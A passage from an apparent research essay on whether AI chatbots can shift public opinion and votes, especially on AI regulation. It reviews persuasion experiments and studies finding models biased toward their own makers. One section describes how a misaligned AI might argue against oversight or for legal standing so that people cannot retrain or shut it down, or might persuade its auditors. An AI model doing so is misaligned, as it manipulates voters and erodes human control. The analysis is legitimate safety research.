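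These correlations are less informative than they seem. With 15 combinations, the confidence interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies it is even wider. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, so there was little variation for attitudes to explain. Finally, the correlations compare versions of the chatbot rather than people, so someone whose opinion changed could still have been more likely to sign because of it.

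The chatbots mainly changed the attitudes of people who had not supported the petition, but they mainly increased signing among people who already supported it. Much of their effect on action therefore came from mobilising existing supporters rather than persuading others.

Signing a petition resembles turning out to vote more than choosing how to vote, because someone who agrees with a petition still has to do something they would otherwise have skipped. A voter already filling in a ballot needs no extra effort to vote "yes" instead of "no", so a change of opinion should lead to a change of vote more easily. Hill and colleagues found some support for this in county results from 2000, where even short-lived advertising effects carried over into votes. The gap between opinion and action may be larger on obscure questions at the bottom of the ballot, because people can leave them blank.

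The fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that effects on action can fade too. After a conversation with an AI, people gave 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, while professional canvassers raised giving by 6.6 points. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again, and neither effect was detectable. Fading matters little to a campaign that can collect donations or signatures right after the conversation. But unless voting has already begun, a campaign seeking votes has to wait for the election, and the effect may fade before then.

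### A rough estimate of the effect on an election

The effect on the vote is roughly the share of voters reached, times the effect on their vote choice, times the share of that effect that remains when they vote. Suppose chatbots reach 5% of voters a month before a ballot-measure vote and raise support among them by 10 points, and a third of that effect lasts until they vote. The "yes" share of the vote then rises by 0.05 × 10 × 1/3, or about 0.17 points. If the same conversations take place on the day people vote, the effect has no time to fade and the increase is 0.5 points.

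The table varies these assumptions. All the figures are illustrative, and a 10-point effect on vote choice would be far too high for a presidential election.

| Situation | Voters reached | Effect on their vote choice | Share left | Change in vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month before the vote | 5% | 10 points | One third | 0.17 points |
| On the day people vote | 5% | 10 points | All | 0.5 points |
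| One month before, using an advertisement that every voter sees | 0.9% | 10 points | One third | 0.03 points |
| On the day, with 60% of users pushed towards "yes" and 40% towards "no" | 5% | 10 points in either direction | All | 0.1 points |

The last row is probably closer to how ordinary chatbots would influence voters who ask for help, because a chatbot's answers depend partly on what each user says. Chatbots could change many people's votes this way and barely change the result. A consistent bias in a widely used model would have a larger net effect, even if it was weaker in each conversation.

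An increase of 0.5 points in vote share changes the margin by a full point, which could matter in a close vote. Oregon's 2008 measure on the political use of public resources was decided by a margin of that size. Such an increase would be more likely if people consulted a chatbot while filling in their ballots. Postal voters fill in theirs at different times over the last weeks of the campaign, so a persuasive chatbot would not need to reach them all on a single day.

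## Whether questions about AI are open to an AI persuader

A voter who asks a chatbot about a proposal to test AI systems before release is consulting one of the products that the proposal would regulate. If the chatbot argued against the proposal, the voter might be unusually easy to persuade. The argument for thinking so has five premises:

1. The political parties have not fixed their positions on AI.
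2. Most people know little about the policy choices.
3. Their opinions on those choices are weak.
4. People will accept arguments about AI from an AI.
5. Voters and governments will make the main decisions while all of this is still true.

The argument could still hold if some of these turned out to be false. Chatbots have changed many people's opinions on the minimum wage, on which the parties took sides long ago, so they could probably do the same on AI after the parties settle their positions. But if people dismissed anything an AI told them about AI, it could not persuade them, however little they knew or however weak their opinions were.

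### Why an AI system might argue about AI policy

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Whatever those goals are, people can obstruct them by inspecting the system, retraining it or switching it off. Rules on oversight affect how easily people can do this, so weaker rules would help the system even if it did not value power or survival for their own sake. Legal standing could help it too, because a developer would find it harder to correct or delete a model that could own property, sign contracts or challenge the decision in court.

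Such a system would not have to persuade a whole electorate. In their study of debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could use persuasion to influence important decisions, including the judgements of the people who audit them. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) raises the broader possibility that models with pro-AI values could change human attitudes in ways that reduce safety.

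A chatbot could also favour the AI industry for more ordinary reasons. Its developer might train it to do so, or its training might produce a slant that nobody chose. The voter would hear the same arguments in each case. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) points out that people's biases differ, while hundreds of millions of copies of a model share the same ones. Even a small shared slant could therefore change the result of a close vote.

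### Where the parties stand

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found that AI and automation were not prominent in parties' platforms or social media posts in Europe or the United States. They suggest that parties may think it too early to commit themselves, because nobody knows which voters the technology will help or harm.

In the United States, AI has become a more partisan issue, but much of the dispute is about whether chatbots are politically biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports that President Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Prominent Democrats have complained that models may reproduce the group biases of the people who wrote their training data. Voters can learn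 from these statements whether their party trusts chatbots, but very little about whether it wants the government to audit them.

Trump's statements about AI risk changed over the autumn of 2026. In September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press story *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. In early November, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* that he did not mind "guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

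Republicans could quote these statements to support or oppose modest safety rules. The last is the clearest, and it would become a strong party cue if other Republicans repeated it. For now, the premise that the parties have not fixed their positions seems roughly right for the details of oversight, but less so for whether to regulate heavily.

The lack of a party cue helps other persuaders as well as AI. A statement from a party's leader could undo a chatbot's effect on what the party's voters think about audits, or reinforce it if the leader and the chatbot agreed.

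### What people know about AI

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and rewarded correct answers to factual questions. They asked how systems such as ChatGPT work and offered three answers: by prediction techniques, by a predefined set of rules, or by a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Only 24% chose prediction, the correct answer, which is less than the third expected from random guessing. Many people therefore seem to have had a mistaken idea of the technology rather than no idea at all. When asked to estimate the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, only about 12% came within five of the correct figure, and most people guessed too high.

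These results are two years old, and more people have used chatbots since. They also cover the technology, not the policy choices. Someone can have a sensible opinion on food safety inspections without knowing any chemistry, and an engineer who understands language models may not know what the law requires of the companies that build them. A better quiz would test whether people know who can inspect a model today and what a proposed rule would change.

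The Program for Public Consultation (2026) asked Americans about specific AI policies: whether new AI programs should first have to pass a test designed by the government, whether the government should be able to audit programs already in use, and whether it should create a federal agency for AI. Few people are likely to have thought about who would write the test, or what would happen to a program that failed. The question about tests and audits also includes reasons to say yes, such as protecting data privacy and avoiding unintended bias. A large majority in favour would therefore not show that people had firm opinions, or even that they had any opinion before they read the question.

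### Dislike of AI and opinions on policy

People can have weak opinions on AI policy but strong feelings about AI. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, found that Americans disliked both AI and the companies that make it. Although the researchers tried to word their questions neutrally, several respondents complained that the survey favoured the industry, and one wrote that AI was "the ruination of the entire world". People who add comments to a survey probably feel more strongly than the rest, but the late-2024 survey also found widespread pessimism. About 66% of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

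Battiston and colleagues then tested whether arguments could change these views. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an invented politician or to read nothing. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

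| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses in their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

After reading three paragraphs from a fictional politician, the optimistic and pessimistic groups were 9.3 points apart on whether politicians should act, which works out to about half that for a single message.

The pessimistic statement also seems to have had more effect than the optimistic one, although most people already wanted intervention, which left less room to move up than down. The difference is 4.1 points, with an interval from about 0 to 8. If the difference is real, a chatbot that argued for leaving AI alone would have a harder task than one that warned about it. Even the balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention.

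The statements had less predictable effects on support for particular policies. Reading any of them, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. We would expect this if people wanted something done about AI but had few views on what. The clearest exceptions were a robot tax, which was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one, and innovation tax credits, which gained 3 to 4 points from the optimistic and balanced statements.

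People who started out positive about the technology changed their views more in response to the pessimistic statement, and people who started out negative changed theirs more in response to the optimistic one, as the simplest Bayesian model predicts. Battiston and colleagues suggest that AI may therefore not divide voters the way earlier economic shocks did. But their politician was fictional, so the experiment only shows how people respond to arguments before they know where the real parties stand, and the results may not hold once well-known leaders take opposite sides.

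Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did when the survey offered them a link, which is another sign of weak commitment. Leaving a survey to sign something in public takes some effort, so the gap doesn't prove that the other 40% had no real opinion. Asking the policy questions again some months later would be a better test.

General dislike of AI may protect people from AI persuasion less than it seems to. In the experiments with debaters, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group. Those policies were not about AI, but the results show that people who start out opposed can still be persuaded. Distrust of AI companies is also different from support for oversight. Someone who distrusts these companies might welcome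 a law that stopped them from altering or deleting their models without permission, but the same law could protect a misaligned system from correction.

### What the votes of 2026 can show

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The industry lost almost everywhere, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

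The results show how people voted but not how they would have voted without the industry's campaign, so they don't establish that voters could not be persuaded. Suppose 58% of a town votes for a restriction after the industry has campaigned against it. If 68% would have voted for it without the campaign, the industry moved the vote by 10 points and still lost. If 58% would have voted for it anyway, the campaign had no effect.

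Comparing each side's spending would not solve this, just as it did not in the older studies of ballot measures. A clear answer would require a randomly chosen control group, as in Oregon.

Spending on candidates raises the same problem. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that AI companies and their executives are giving more to political campaigns. Suppose a group funded by the industry backs 20 candidates in primaries and 16 of them win. This would suggest that its spending helped if most of the 16 had been behind, but would show little if the group had chosen the favourites. A group that wants access to lawmakers has good reason to do so. Its rivals may also have backed some of the same candidates.

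Even an accurate measurement of an advertisement's effect on a primary might reveal nothing about opinions on AI, because an advertisement paid for by an AI company can be about immigration or the cost of living. A voter who responds to it may never learn that AI was the reason for the spending.

The data-centre votes are an even poorer guide to opinions on oversight. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, and residents can vote on those grounds without any view on who should audit a language model. They may also have firm opinions about a building planned nearby but be undecided about AI in general.

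Voters' preference for what they know may also have helped the opponents, because a "yes" to a restriction changes the rules but keeps the town as it is. On other AI questions, the same preference could favour either side. People who are unsure about a new inspection agency may prefer to do without one, which would help an AI persuader that opposed oversight. But the preference would hinder a persuader arguing for legal rights for AI systems if people who are unsure would rather leave the law alone.

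### Accepting arguments about AI from an AI

People usually give less weight to a source with an obvious interest in the outcome. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a related idea by telling people that a chatbot was biased against their party. Between December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them while remaining truthful.

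Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. A second read that AI models can be biased, though not in any particular direction, and that companies try to correct this. A third read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth saw a stronger version of that warning, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, next to a politician from the opposing party.

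| Before the conversation | Change in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in the change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | −1.20 | |
| Warning of bias towards the other party | −0.93 | 23% (9 to 35%) |
| Stronger warning, with photograph | −0.86 | 28% (16 to 40%) |

Most of the change remained even with the stronger warning. The share of committed believers who completely reversed their view fell further, from 34% to 22%. People who saw the stronger warning also wrote more, argued more with the chatbot, and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. A warning could therefore reduce a chatbot's influence partly by making people avoid later conversations.

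The warnings probably reduced persuasion by somewhat more than 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had just agreed with a mistaken belief, and some of them would have agreed less when asked again even without a conversation. If that effect accounted for 0.2 points of the change in every group, the conversation itself moved people by 1.00 points after the blank screen and 0.66 after the stronger warning, a reduction of 34%.

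Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that telling people a chatbot had been instructed to persuade them halved its effect. If suspicion reduced persuasion on AI policy by 28% to 50%, an AI that would otherwise move opinion by 13.9 points, the average in the UK experiments with debaters, would still move it by 7 to 10 points. Professional canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points in those experiments, on subjects where people had no reason to suspect them.

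The figures in this calculation come from other subjects, and people may react differently when an AI argues about AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. But someone reading about AI regulation might see the label as a sign of a conflict of interest, which a reader of a message about taxes would have no reason to do. In the UK experiments with debaters, nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, so those results give little indication of how knowing this would affect a conversation about AI.

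The conflict of interest could also matter less than expected. Some people may treat a chatbot as an expert on AI, just as they might treat a doctor as an expert on health care reform. Others may not think of it as having interests. The people who distrust AI most are probably the least likely to ask a chatbot about it, which would leave an audience more trusting than the general public.

### Whether chatbots already favour AI

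Some chatbots favour their makers in ways that users would find hard to notice, and therefore to suspect. Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and asked about them in 25 ways. They rated how favourable each answer was and tested whether models' answers favoured their own company over the others.

Finke and Casper found evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their own companies, but no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On their scale, a score of 1 means that a model always defended its own company and always condemned the others, and 0 means that it treated them the same. xAI's models scored 0.15, so they tended to favour xAI but still sometimes criticised it.

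One prompt asked whether a story about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. DeepSeek's model answered that the allegation alone did not justify more regulation, and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits for taking copyrighted material. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable. The answer is defensible, and a user who saw only that conversation could not tell whether the model would have defended another company in the same way.

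Betley and colleagues tested AI models' forecasts for bias. In one test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias in this test, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the estimate was biased.

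The researchers caution against using their tests to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude. The results for OpenAI also differ between the two studies, with a bias in discussions of bad news but none in the forecasts. Finding no bias on one kind of question therefore doesn't rule out bias on another.

Both studies compare how a model treats its own company with how it treats other AI companies. This is a good way to detect loyalty to a maker, but it can't detect a bias that favours the whole industry. If every model argued equally against audits of every AI company, the measured bias would be zero. For questions about AI regulation or legal standing, such a bias may matter more than loyalty to one company.

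There is some evidence that models favour AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models repeatedly ranked AI and machine learning first when asked to recommend options in several fields. But a model that recommends AI as a career or an investment might still favour strict oversight of it, as many people who work on the technology do.

Testing for a bias on policy is difficult because researchers need a standard for a fair answer. They could compare a model's answers about AI policy with its answers to similar questions about another industry, for example by asking whether the government should test AI programs before release and whether it should test medical devices. If the answers were consistently more lenient towards AI, the model might be biased, or the answers might reflect a real difference between the two industries. Human experts who disagree about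 regulation could judge which explanation better fits the reasons the model gives.

### AI compared with other subjects

No experiment appears to have tested directly whether an AI persuader has more effect on questions about AI than on other subjects. The closest is *DeliberationBench*, in which Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans to discuss one of 12 topics with one of six models, or to talk about travel instead. Six topics were about chatbots, including how human-like they should be and whether they should use people's past conversations. The other six were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The models had no instructions to persuade.

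On a scale from 0 to 10, the average person's answers changed by 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots and by 0.94 on the other political questions. The first figure is almost 40% larger, as the argument about weak opinions would predict. But both figures measure how far each person moved in either direction. If half of a group moves up by one point and half moves down by one, the average change is 1 even though average opinion is unchanged. People who answer at random would also show a large change without being persuaded.

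The larger figure may therefore mean that people's opinions about chatbots were less stable, that the conversations changed those opinions more, or both. Participants' own accounts suggest no difference between subjects, since about 44% said the conversation had changed their views, both for chatbots and for the other subjects.

*DeliberationBench* also offers one possible standard of fairness, because its questions came from earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary people read balanced material, questioned experts and discussed the proposals with each other. On the questions about chatbots, conversations with the models tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern. This is mild evidence that the models of 2025 didn't have a strong self-serving bias, at least on how companies should design chatbots. The evidence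 doesn't cover audits, government tests or legal standing, and the models could still be biased on a few questions despite the general correlation.

The 707 UK issues included some on AI, but too few for a useful comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues produced part of the set by having GPT-4o divide 15 policy areas into 90 sub-topics and write four stances on each, two liberal and two conservative. One sub-topic was "AI regulation and ethics". The researchers later removed unsuitable stances, so this sub-topic supplied at most four, although other stances on AI may have come from the opinion polls used for the rest of the set. The effects on four stances could easily differ from the overall average because of their wording or how many people already agreed with them.

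A suitable experiment would vary both the subject and whether people are told that they are talking to an AI. Participants could discuss mandatory government tests for either AI programs or medical devices with a model that argued against the tests. Half of each group would learn that their partner was an AI, and half would learn nothing about it. If people suspect a conflict of interest, learning that their partner is an AI should reduce persuasion more when the subject is AI.

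Suppose that it reduced a 10-point effect by 28% on AI and had no effect on medical devices, a difference of 2.8 points. If individual responses had a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 6,400 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, less than a tenth of the number in the 2025 UK experiments.

### Whether the decisions will come too soon

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that most people in their control group did not yet have strong opinions about the political bias of chatbots, but the researchers expect AI to become a more partisan subject. If it does, voters may have few party cues for only a short time, though how short depends on the question. People may soon know what their party thinks of AI in general, but not what it thinks about who should be allowed to inspect a model's training records.

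More technical questions may stay obscure for longer, but voters are less likely to decide them. Officials and legislators will probably settle most of the details of AI oversight. They know more than the average voter, and in the experiment with Rand Paul's article on the flat tax, policy professionals changed their views about half as much as other participants. That is still a noticeable change, and a persuader would have to reach far fewer people. Some of them may already use chatbots to research the policies they are working on.

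A legislature can tighten a weak law, but first it has to find out that the law is too weak. If the law doesn't require audits, or lets a company choose its own auditors, the legislature may see less evidence of problems. An early success for an AI persuader could therefore make later ones easier.

Any change of opinion also has to last until the decision. In the UK experiments with debaters, only about 14% of AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months, which seems too little to matter for a law that takes years to pass. But those participants had usually discussed each policy only once, and many people use chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. If they did, a chatbot with a consistent slant could renew its influence for as long as people kept asking it about AI.
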